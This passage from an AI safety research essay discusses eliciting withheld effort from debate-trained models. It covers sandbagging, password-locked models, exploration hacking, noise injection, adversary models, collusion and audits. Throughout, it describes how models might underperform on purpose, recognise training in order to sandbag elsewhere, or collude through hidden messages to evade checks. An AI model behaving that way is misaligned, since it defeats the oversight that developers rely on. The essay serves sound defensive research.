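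Neither study is very reassuring about a model that withholds its best objection. If the model mentions the crash in one of every thousand replies, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of 50 sampled critiques will mention it.

### No policy had a side of its own

In these experiments, models underperformed deliberately only when researchers had prompted or fine-tuned them to do so. Nobody measured whether a model that had come to favour one side on its own would protect it by arguing the other side weakly.

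It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Instructed sandbagging may be easier to remove because it serves no goal of the model's own, while a model that sandbags for its own goal might keep doing so despite the lower reward. But instructed sandbagging may also be harder to remove, because the prompt repeats the instruction in every debate however much the weights change, while training could directly alter a preference stored in the weights. The fine-tuned critic comes closest to having a stored preference, but it had only a habit of agreeing about health, not an outcome it was trying to bring about.

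The tasks were also easier to score than the ones developers would need the check for. The researchers could measure recovery because mathematics problems, multiple-choice tests and questions about a story have known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. On such questions, a critic might lose little reward by leaving out its best objection.

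Scoring answers also misses much of the underperformance that the check is meant to detect. In the two experiments by Brown and colleagues, underperforming meant choosing a wrong option or agreeing with a lie, which is easy to count. A policy that withheld only its decisive objection would still have argued against the release, so a count of verdicts would miss it. To catch it, researchers would have to find out which claims a policy favours before training starts, then track the strength of its arguments for and against those claims during training.

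## Fine-tuning a model to bring back withheld effort

If a policy never writes the objection about the crash, the developer can get someone else to write it and train the policy on it. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of good outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more likely. Effort elicitation is further training, by supervised fine-tuning or another method, meant to make a model show an ability it has been withholding.

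The advantage over reinforcement learning is visible in the update. For simplicity, treat all the replies that name the crash as a single output, b*. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(b* | a).

In the basic policy-gradient method, b* contributes on average

π(b* | a) · A · ∇ log π(b* | a),

where A is the reply's reward minus the usual reward. The direction is the same, but reinforcement learning multiplies it by the probability that the policy writes b* in the first place. If that probability is one in a million, the average push towards b* is at least a million times weaker than under fine-tuning. The policy's reluctance to write b* doesn't weaken the fine-tuning update at all, and if anything the update is larger for text the model finds unlikely.

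The policy can't block supervised fine-tuning by choosing what to try, but it might still learn too narrow a lesson from the examples, such as naming only the specific crash in the program it was shown.

### Password-locked models

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models with a hidden ability that they can verify. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training each one to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Performance with the password showed how much the model could do, and the researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password. One danger they had in mind was a misaligned model that helps supervise another copy of itself and systematically fails to point out problems in the copy's work.

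On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when the researchers had locked each branch with a different password.

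Reinforcement learning was less reliable, and its success depended on how badly the locked model performed at the start. One method was expert iteration, in which the model writes 640 answers, the researchers keep the best 64, fine-tune the model on those, and repeat. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability, because the locked model sometimes wrote a correct program while imitating the weaker model. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that hardly ever solved a problem. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct answers to reinforce.

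When Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned a locked model on a few demonstrations of middling quality, reinforcement learning often reached high performance in fewer steps. Fine-tuning on such demonstrations alone made the model better than the demonstrator but left it below its own hidden level. The developer's example arguments for the check may therefore work even if they are worse than the policy's best. They may only have to get the policy to write a strong reply occasionally, after which a zero-sum reward can make such replies common.

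However, a password lock is a simple switch, and brief fine-tuning may install it only superficially. In a toy task, small models that the researchers locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a model imitating a weak one still succeeds occasionally, whereas a model that deliberately withheld effort might give reinforcement learning no successes to reward.

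### Models that resisted reinforcement learning

In *Exploration Hacking*, researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, to underperform deliberately on coding tasks that appeared to be part of a safety evaluation and to work normally on the rest. The original model passed about 65% of test cases. The altered model still passed about 65% on ordinary tasks, but only about 20% in the evaluation setting.

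In that setting, a version lightly trained to underperform scored two or three times as high after being rewarded for correct code. A version with more of the underperformance training hardly improved, though it still did well on ordinary tasks. In a second experiment, a model answered questions about hazardous biology using a search tool. Reinforcement learning made its answers in the evaluation setting worse, even though the reward was mainly for accuracy.

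Supervised fine-tuning restored the performance of all these models. The lightly trained coding model returned to its ordinary level after about 80 steps, and the strongly trained one after about 100. The biology model went from 80% accuracy to 98% in ten steps, and its performance on a separate set of virology questions recovered within 60 steps.

The coding examples came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model of the same family. This is encouraging because it means the examples did not have to come from a model as capable as the one being fine-tuned. But the researchers kept only the high-scoring solutions, which they could identify because code comes with tests. In the biology experiment, half of the 2,560 examples carried the marker that had triggered the model's underperformance. The fine-tuning therefore showed the model what to do in the situation where it had been holding back. A developer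 could arrange this only by knowing what that situation was.

The researchers describe these results as a sense check, since developers often won't have complete examples of good behaviour on the tasks that worry them. They also expected the suppression to be easy to reverse, because narrow fine-tuning had produced it and the models reasoned openly about underperforming.

### Examples on the wrong topic

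A contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic showed, among other things, how close the examples must be to the withheld topic. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. "Cedar" imitated a weaker model on almost everything, while "Oak" did so only on hacking challenges in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

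The blue team got one model out of five right when it could only read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activations, and two when it could also train the models. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than these scores suggest. Fine-tuning on one correct transcript of a task, written by a stronger model, restored full performance on that task for both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, and the researchers confirmed only afterwards that it worked there.

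Fine-tuning on examples from other tasks brought back Cedar's withheld effort but not Oak's. After training on a single science question, Cedar gained 17 percentage points on the hacking challenges and 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak's score on the hacking challenges barely changed, whichever other task the researchers trained it on.

This looks inconsistent with the password experiments, where recovery spread easily between subjects. A likely explanation is that most of those models, like Cedar, underperformed on every subject, so a good answer in any subject contradicted what the model was doing. Oak already did well on other tasks, so more good examples of those tasks gave it nothing to correct. The slow recovery on health questions that Brown and colleagues saw in debate training also fits this pattern.

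A model that argues weakly only against its own software releases would resemble Oak. The developer therefore needs examples about the releases themselves, or examples covering so many topics that the one where the model withholds effort is probably among them.

A model with a goal of its own could exploit this gap. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well wherever it recognises training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. It could recognise training from easily checked answers, or from text in the conversation that it would not have written. Effort elicitation is therefore reliable only if the model cannot tell the training examples from the claims that the developer wants checked. None of the successes above tests this condition, because those models had a fixed habit and weren't trying to protect it.

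For software, the developer could take examples from past releases whose bugs were found only later. These would be harder for a policy to recognise as training material than bugs an engineer inserted for the purpose.

### Disturbing the weights or the activations

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that requires no examples. They reasoned that small random changes to a model's weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt whatever causes a sandbagging model to underperform before they damage the ability underneath. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights, tested the model at each level, repeated this with five different draws of noise, and divided the best score m by the original score b:

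φ = m / b.

For models performing normally, φ never exceeded about 1.14. For models that were password-locked or had been told to underperform, it ranged from about 1.18 to more than 10. The most realistic case was Mistral Large, which was told to do its best but came across a note saying that a high score in mathematics would prevent its deployment. It solved two thirds of 30 problems. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

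A ratio can make a partial recovery look impressive. A model that goes from 5% to 25% has a φ of 5, but if it is capable of 85%, it has recovered only a quarter of what it was withholding:

(25 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 0.25.

Later results are less favourable. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their two models sandbagged and 1.04 where the same models performed well, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) compared methods on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning restored the hidden ability in all of them, and noise restored it in none. Noise is a poor substitute for fine-tuning, but it did temporarily raise the scores of the underperforming models in *Exploration Hacking*, so it can still be worth trying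 as a warning sign that takes little compute.

For the check, a developer could ask many noisy copies of the policy to argue against the release and keep the most damaging reply. Most copies could write rubbish as long as one named the crash. But picking the lowest score also favors replies that the judge scored too low by mistake. With eight votes per exchange, a reply that truly leaves the claim at 0.85 will still appear to push it below the 0.7 threshold about 11% of the time. Among 20 such replies, there is an 89% chance that at least one appears to defeat the claim. The developer would have to ask the judge for fresh votes on the chosen reply before trusting the result.

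Le and colleagues' own method, reference-grafting, is more precise. They record a model's internal activations while it answers honestly and while it withholds, and take the direction v that separates the two averages. At a few selected layers, they then replace the part of each activation h that lies along v with its honest value t*:

h → h − (h · v)v + t*v.

This restored between 94% and 101% of the lost performance in the eleven models without changing their weights. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find v. It also worked on a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when it detected signs of an evaluation. The results on code varied more between models.

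It is difficult to record the policy being honest. A researcher with a password-locked model can supply the password, but no password makes a policy argue sincerely against its own release. The developer could record it arguing against a release in which it has no stake, but the difference between the two recordings might then reflect the subject matter rather than the effort. The developer also couldn't confidently use a direction from a model organism, since Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from models told to underperform didn't work on models fine-tuned to do so.

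### Where strong opposing arguments would come from

Apparently no one has published a test of eliciting withheld effort from a model that argues both sides of a question. Experiments so far have mostly used tasks with a correct answer, where a good training example is a correct solution. A good example for the opposing side has to be an argument that identifies what is wrong with one particular claim.

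The code-critique task in the password experiments comes closest to this case. Greenblatt and colleagues took working programs written by GPT-4 and had GPT-4 insert a mistake into each and explain it. The locked model then had to say what was wrong with each program. They used a separate model that turns text into numbers to measure how close the critique was in meaning to GPT-4's explanation, and counted it as correct if it was close enough.

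Fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations helped after only a few examples but levelled off well below the model's performance with the password. Fine-tuning recovered almost all of the lost performance when it used critiques by the strong model that the locked model had originally learned to imitate. The researchers think the locked model couldn't reproduce GPT-4's explanations well. A policy could have the same trouble with a brilliant human debater's argument, if it would never put the point that way. Human arguments are also slow and expensive to collect, though the single-demonstration results suggest that a developer might not need many.

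Weaker models that the developer trusts are a cheaper source of training arguments. The success of Qwen3-4B's solutions is promising, but those solutions could be tested to separate the good from the bad, and there is no equivalent test for arguments. If the developer keeps the arguments that the judge finds most persuasive, the training data could include the invented licensing problem as well as the crash. A weaker model will also miss flaws that are too subtle for it.

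Planted flaws address the first of these problems because the developer knows the answer. For example, an engineer can change a working program so that a particular input crashes it, then train the model to name that input. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* recommends training critics and debaters aggressively on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. In a debate, these should include flaws in the other side's argument as well as in the work under discussion. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) makes a related case for collections of reasoning in which experts have marked the errors, so that researchers can check a model's criticisms against them.

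Planted flaws can also help measure withheld effort. If a policy finds 90% of the bugs planted in other people's software but only 40% of equally difficult bugs planted in its own, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

Better examples won't entirely remove one limit of this method. Redwood Research points out that a policy might withhold only the objections it is confident no person could have found. No human-written example would include such an objection, even though people might understand it once they heard it and it would then be useful to the judge. The policy could learn to report every known kind of bug and still withhold the most important one.

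A model that withholds only the objections it considers beyond human ability has to be right about what people can find. If it withholds an objection about a flaw that an engineer planted, the developer can train on the missed example. Redwood Research suggests that this correction might spread. The model would begin to raise a few more of the objections it had been hiding, training would reinforce those, and it could eventually stop hiding them. The post also suggests training several different models together on the best output any of them produces, so that they would all have to agree on what to hide.

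No one knows whether corrections spread like this. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning unlocked the password-locked models reasonably but not extremely quickly, which is some evidence against a rapid spread.

*FindTheFlaws* cites earlier work in which people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found without help. If a developer can trust the assisting model, the training examples can include flaws that no person would have noticed alone.

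### Revealing an ability or teaching one

If the policy's opposing arguments improve after fine-tuning, it may have stopped holding back, or it may have learned something new. Either is fine for the check, because the developer only needs the policy to mention the crash it previously left out. But how far the developer should trust the policy with anything else depends heavily on which one happened.

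The auditing games show how difficult it is to tell from a gain after fine-tuning whether a model was sandbagging. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, including one that gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions after training on a single transcript. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points with fine-tuning but by only 13 with its password, so much of the fine-tuning gain went beyond what the password lock was hiding. The blue team also used whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would exaggerate the gain whether or not a model was sandbagging.

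One example cannot teach a model very much, so a large gain after training on one is usually attributed to an ability the model already had. This is plausible, but an example can also show an honest model what kind of answer the developer wants. For instance, a model that kept criticizing variable names might have misunderstood the task rather than withheld effort.

Improvements beyond what the examples cover are more informative. If every example is about a crash and the policy starts to report security holes, it can't have learned to find them from the examples. The developer could also compare topics by fine-tuning one copy of the policy on objections to releases it favours and another on the same number of objections to releases it doesn't care about, then testing each on new claims of the kind it trained on. If fine-tuning teaches a new skill, both copies should improve by similar amounts,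 provided they started from the same level. A policy that was holding back should improve more on the releases it favours, because it was already trying on the others.

### Practice at defending falsehoods

A model that gets better at arguing against claims will also get better at arguing against true ones. Once the developer restores its effort, the model may invent arithmetic errors and quotations, as the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues did.

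Supervised fine-tuning is less likely to teach dishonesty than a zero-sum reward, which reinforces any argument that wins. The developer chooses the examples and can leave out the dishonest ones. When the examples use programs with planted flaws, the opposing side is always right, because the program does crash. The model therefore practises honest criticism and isn't rewarded for bluffing.

If every program in the training data is faulty, the policy may learn that there is always a fault to report, and make one up when it can't find any. The natural remedy is to include sound programs, each with an example reply that identifies the least certain part of the case for release and says that it found no error. But a policy that withholds effort on purpose can then hide it by giving the same reply about a release that it can predict will crash.

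The right proportion of sound programs depends on whether it would be worse for the developer if the model missed a planted flaw or reported one that isn't there. The developer can measure how often each mistake happens on programs kept out of training. A model that reports a bug in a supposedly sound program may be right, so an engineer would have to run the program before counting the report as a mistake. There is no program to run when the claim is about which of two policies a government should adopt. A developer can still plant a false statistic or an invalid step in the supporting argument, but can't plant an overall verdict that everyone would accept as wrong.

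## Giving the opposing side to a separate model

Fine-tuning works only if the policy ends up arguing sincerely against claims it favours. A developer who doesn't want to depend on that can give the opposing side to an adversary model with different weights.

The adversary did not write the software change, so it has no obvious incentive to get the release approved. It also writes only replies, so it loses 0.30 in reward if it criticizes variable names instead of naming the crash, whereas a policy that maximizes the two roles' combined reward can reply weakly at no overall loss. The developer can train the adversary on 1 − r alone, so training to defend claims doesn't interfere with training to oppose them.

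### Why two advocates can be cheaper than one investigator

Economists have studied a similar choice in courts, which hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer even though neither's main job is to find the truth. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) suggest that courts do this because it is hard to pay one person to investigate both sides.

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision maker chooses decision A, decision B or the status quo. A is best if there is evidence only for A, B is best if there is evidence only for B, and the status quo is best if there is evidence for both or neither. Searching for evidence on one side takes an agent effort K and succeeds with probability x. The decision maker cannot prove how hard anyone searched or what they found, so pay can depend only on the decision.

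Suppose one agent investigates both sides and receives w whenever the decision is A or B. If it searches only one side, it earns w with probability x. Searching both sides changes the probability to 2x(1 − x), because two conflicting findings cancel out and leave the status quo. The second search is worth the effort only if

w · x(1 − 2x) ≥ K.

An agent that already has evidence for A could lose its payment by finding evidence for B. Two advocates don't have this problem if each receives w only when its own side wins. As long as the other advocate is searching too, each will search if

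w · x(1 − x) ≥ K,

which a smaller payment satisfies. With K = 1, the lowest payments that keep both searches going have these expected costs:

| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | One agent for both sides | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.50 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | No payment works | 2 |

The two searches take 2 units of effort, so the advocates are paid only enough to cover that effort. A single agent has to be paid more as it gets better at finding evidence, which counts against the hope that a more capable policy will oppose itself more thoroughly.

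### Which assumptions fit language models

Like the decision maker, a developer cannot see how hard a model tried, and the reward it gives the model depends on the judge's verdict.

The single agent in the economic model receives one payment for the whole job. A developer can separate the incentives by rewarding each role's text on its own, even if both roles share the same weights. The economic model therefore supports separate rewards more directly than separate AI models. Different weights matter when a policy plans across both roles or has a preference about the verdict itself.

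The agents in the model care about pay and effort, and have no preference between A and B. A language model may have the opposite priorities, since it has little reason to avoid effort unless the developer penalises long answers. An adversary with a preference could even be useful. *Partisan Advocates* (*Bulletin of Economic Research*) extends the model and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision maker's has a stronger incentive to look for information, but reveals less of what it finds. In the check, an adversary that thought the release was a bad idea would probably search hard for flaws. Its silence about the release's strengths would do little harm, because the policy is there to describe them.

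Beniers and colleagues also assume that agents cannot forge or conceal evidence, but language models can do both. And a policy that already knows about the crash doesn't need an incentive to search for it. A 1986 model by Milgrom and Roberts, which Beniers and colleagues summarise, is closer to this situation because its agents already have information, which they can hide but not alter. A decision maker who doesn't draw conclusions from their silence is more likely to learn the facts if the agents want different decisions. This is a reason to choose an adversary whose preferences, as well as rewards, differ from the policy's.

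Collusion could remove the benefit of a second agent. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) compares one expert who gathers two signals with two who gather one each, where experts can report whatever they like. Without collusion, two experts are better. One is better if the experts can collude with each other and the decision maker can also bribe one expert to contradict the other, which reduces the other's pay. A developer has no motive for such a bribe, since a lower reward saves it no money. If the experts can only coordinate their reports after gathering information, either arrangement may be better. Even this result doesn't transfer directly, because when two experts can't collude, the best contract pays them for agreeing, while a zero-sum reward scheme rewards the adversary for changing the judge's mind.

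Beniers and colleagues add a reason to let the adversary go second. When two agents search at the same time, one agent's early discovery can change how much the other gains by continuing. If they search in turn, the decision maker can set the second agent's pay according to what the first one found, but the decision is slower or the agents search less. Debate training can do something similar by comparing several replies to the same case for release, so that the adversary isn't penalised for facing an unusually strong case.

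### How separate the adversary should be

The developer has several possible opponents, starting with the policy itself under a different prompt.

| Opponent | Preferences it may share with the policy | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different prompt | Everything stored in the weights | Almost none |
| Separately fine-tuned copy | Those the policy had when the developer copied it | Memory and computing time for a second training run |
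| Earlier frozen version | Those that arose before the freeze | Little computing time, but it falls behind the policy |
| Another developer's model | Those that come from similar data and training methods | Access, confidentiality and unknown relative strength |

A new prompt can change a goal that came from the old prompt, but it leaves trained preferences in place. A fine-tuned copy starts with the same preferences, and training it on the opposing side may or may not weaken them. The copy also starts with the same abilities, which is a great advantage.

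A frozen version is most useful when the developer knows roughly when the preference arose. If the policy began to favour its own releases during its latest round of training, a version from before that round should not have the preference. The frozen version also can't learn new ways to mislead the judge. However, a policy that trains against it for long enough can learn which flaws it misses.

A model from another developer will have been trained differently, though probably not entirely so. Many developers train on much of the same public text and use similar kinds of feedback, so both models could, for example, be reluctant to criticise working code. A developer that uses a competitor's model may also have to send the competitor unreleased software, and may be unable to train the model. An open model avoids both problems, if a strong enough one exists.

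### Whether similar models would cooperate

Collusion is easiest between copies of a model, but Brown and colleagues suggest that models with different architectures might also infer that they share goals. Two such models could coordinate through hidden messages in their arguments, or without communicating if each expects the other to reason as it does. Brown and colleagues argue this without measuring how collusion changes with the similarity between models.

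The usual reply is that zero-sum rewards make each model gain by breaking ranks. To see how far this goes, suppose two models take turns at random supporting and opposing releases that contain a crash. These are a model's average rewards, using the scores from the software example:

| | Other model reports crashes | Other model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This model reports crashes | 0.50 | 0.65 |
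| This model stays silent | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A model earns 0.15 more by reporting crashes, whatever the other model does. Companies that fix prices can all profit from the arrangement, but these models earn 0.50 each whether they both stay silent or both report. Reward therefore gives them no reason to collude, and they would need a shared interest in getting releases approved to do so.

That interest would have to be fairly strong if each model chose independently, because the opposing model loses 0.30 in that debate by staying silent. But near-identical copies might not choose independently. If each chooses as if the other will make the same choice, both options give it 0.50, and even a slight preference for approval favours silence. The developer can make this harder by never training the adversary to support claims. The adversary would then lose 0.30 each time it stayed silent, with no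 later debate in which the policy could stay silent in return.

Brown and colleagues note that, to collude, copies would also have to work out that they are the same model and that their goals don't come from their prompts. These requirements make collusion harder, but copies can share a reluctance to mention certain flaws without any such reasoning. The reward won't correct that reluctance if the adversary never mentions those flaws during training, so the incentive to defect is a better defence against models that bargain than against models that share a habit.

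### Measuring whether the two models are equally strong

A model that argues both sides at least has the same abilities on each, but a developer who gives one side to a separate model has to measure whether the two are equally strong.

One procedure uses questions with known answers. For each question, the developer randomly assigns one model the true answer and the other the false one, runs a debate, then swaps the sides and runs another. The judge reads each debate in both orders, in case the judge favours the first or last speaker. The developer then compares the models' win rates by topic, and separately for true and false answers. An adversary that wins only when it has the true answer may be losing its other debates because it is being honest, and a single overall win rate would not show this.

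Anthropic did something close to this in 2023 with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In a round-robin tournament, debaters from different stages of training argued about passages that the judge could not read. They wrote their arguments without seeing each other's. The researchers calculated separate Elo ratings for correct and incorrect answers. Differences in strength between the debaters seriously affected the judge's accuracy. Training the judge reduced this effect and raised its accuracy in debates between equally strong opponents from 73.1% to 77.7%. The models are old, but there is no reason to assume that a stronger judge would be unaffected.

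An average can hide the mismatch that matters. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 debates and gets these invented results:

| Topic | Debates | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 216 | 54% |
| Science and history | 300 | 156 | 52% |
| General programming | 200 | 98 | 49% |
| Security flaws | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All topics | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The models look evenly matched overall, but on security flaws the adversary is about 147 Elo points weaker. If the policy's releases fail mostly because of security flaws, many flawed releases will pass against this adversary. If the adversary wins 30% of 100 independent security debates, its true win rate is probably between 21% and 39%. With only 20 debates, the same result would be compatible with anything from about 10% to 50%, so the developer might not notice that the adversary is weaker. Debates on the same question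 are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The policy can also distort this measurement by arguing badly. If it deliberately loses half of its debates about security, a weak adversary will look like its equal. The developer can compare the policy's performance in these debates with its performance on other security tasks, or plant known bugs in code and count how many each model finds. Neither test is reliable if the policy hides its ability everywhere.

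The adversary has to tell the judge something useful as well as match the policy. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic improved the judge's score by about 7 to 16 percentage points in the three pairings where it helped. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. It endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them.

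These gains depended on the critic being better than the judge at checking answers. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. The judge also had to verify the criticism. gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that didn't benefit, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in at least 78% of correct verdicts in every format.

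*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, recommends testing both conditions whenever a developer moves to a new kind of question. Those tests would help with the check, but Elasky and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides. Their critic was free to agree with the proposer. It was also the same model as the proposer, given a different prompt, so the results don't show that separate weights help.

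### Optimising the two sides separately

Arcadia Alignment came closer to treating the players separately by varying how strongly it optimised each one. It used best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that does best with the judge. In a pool of N outputs, the one with rank k (where N is the best) has a probability of

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being the final choice. The researchers could therefore calculate the effect of different amounts of selection from the same pool, without generating new arguments each time.

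Stronger critiques made no clear difference overall. They seemed to help on programming problems when the proposer could answer the critic, but that effect could have been due to chance. If an ordinary prompted critic is enough, a developer could use another company's model without training it.

Choosing the best of ten critiques can still miss the decisive objection in most debates. If only one of 50 critiques contains it, and that critique does best with the judge, the formula gives about an 18% chance of finding it, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Selection also can't reveal an objection that is absent from the pool.

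The researchers did not give the debaters private reasoning because of the cost. Even without it, generating the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500 per question. Critics often announced several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critics. An adversary that could think first might gain more from optimisation.

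Prover-verifier games are an earlier use of adversarial training with models in different roles. Kirchner and colleagues applied them to language models in 2024, repeatedly training "provers" to write solutions that a small "verifier" could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims for reasoning that is easy to follow and doesn't directly reward true conclusions. It might help a judge understand an argument about a crash, but it would not make a policy mention the crash.

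### Auditing the policy's own opposing arguments

A developer can use a separate adversary for only a random sample of claims. The policy writes both arguments for every claim, and for the sampled claims the adversary writes another reply to the same case for release. If the adversary's replies lower r much more than the policy's do, the policy may be arguing weakly on purpose. The developer should choose the sample after the policy has written its replies, so that the policy can't write stronger replies only for the claims that will be audited.

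A single comparison with eight judge votes per reply is too noisy to be very useful. Even if the true scores are 0.85 and 0.55, the difference of 0.30 is only about 1.4 standard errors. With 64 votes per reply, it is almost four. The adversary may also win by inventing a flaw, so an engineer should run the program on the input the adversary names. Some gap between two writers is normal, so it is more informative to compare the average gap on claims the policy favours with the average gap on similar claims it has no reason to favour.

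Suppose the policy withholds a decisive objection on 2% of 10,000 claims, the developer audits 5% of all claims, and the adversary finds 40% of the withheld objections it has a chance to find. On average, the audit will expose

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4

of the 200 cases. The chance of finding at least one is about 98%, so the audit is a good way to discover the habit. It is a poor way to protect individual releases, since 196 of the withheld objections will go unnoticed. For a release that could do serious damage, the developer should use the adversary every time.

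Penalising the policy for each case found may not deter it either. The audit exposes a given withheld objection only 2% of the time, so the penalty would have to be at least 50 times what the policy gains by withholding it. The policy could also learn to hide only what the adversary is likely to miss. The developer can make better use of the results by fine-tuning the policy on the objections it left out. These come from the topics on which it argued weakly, which the developer would otherwise have to guess. The developer should keep some audited claims out of this training, to test whether the policy has improved on claims it wasn't trained on.

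An audit that finds no withheld objections is harder to interpret, because an adversary that shares the policy's preference won't report the flaws the policy withholds. To measure how often the adversary reports flaws, the developer can add software with planted bugs to the sample. If the adversary reports 40% of the planted bugs and finds no withheld objection in 500 real claims, the policy is probably withholding objections on fewer than 1.5% of claims. That limit applies only to flaws about as easy to find as the planted ones, and only if the adversary treats real releases the same way as the software with planted bugs. A policy more capable than any available adversary could still withhold flaws that only it can find.
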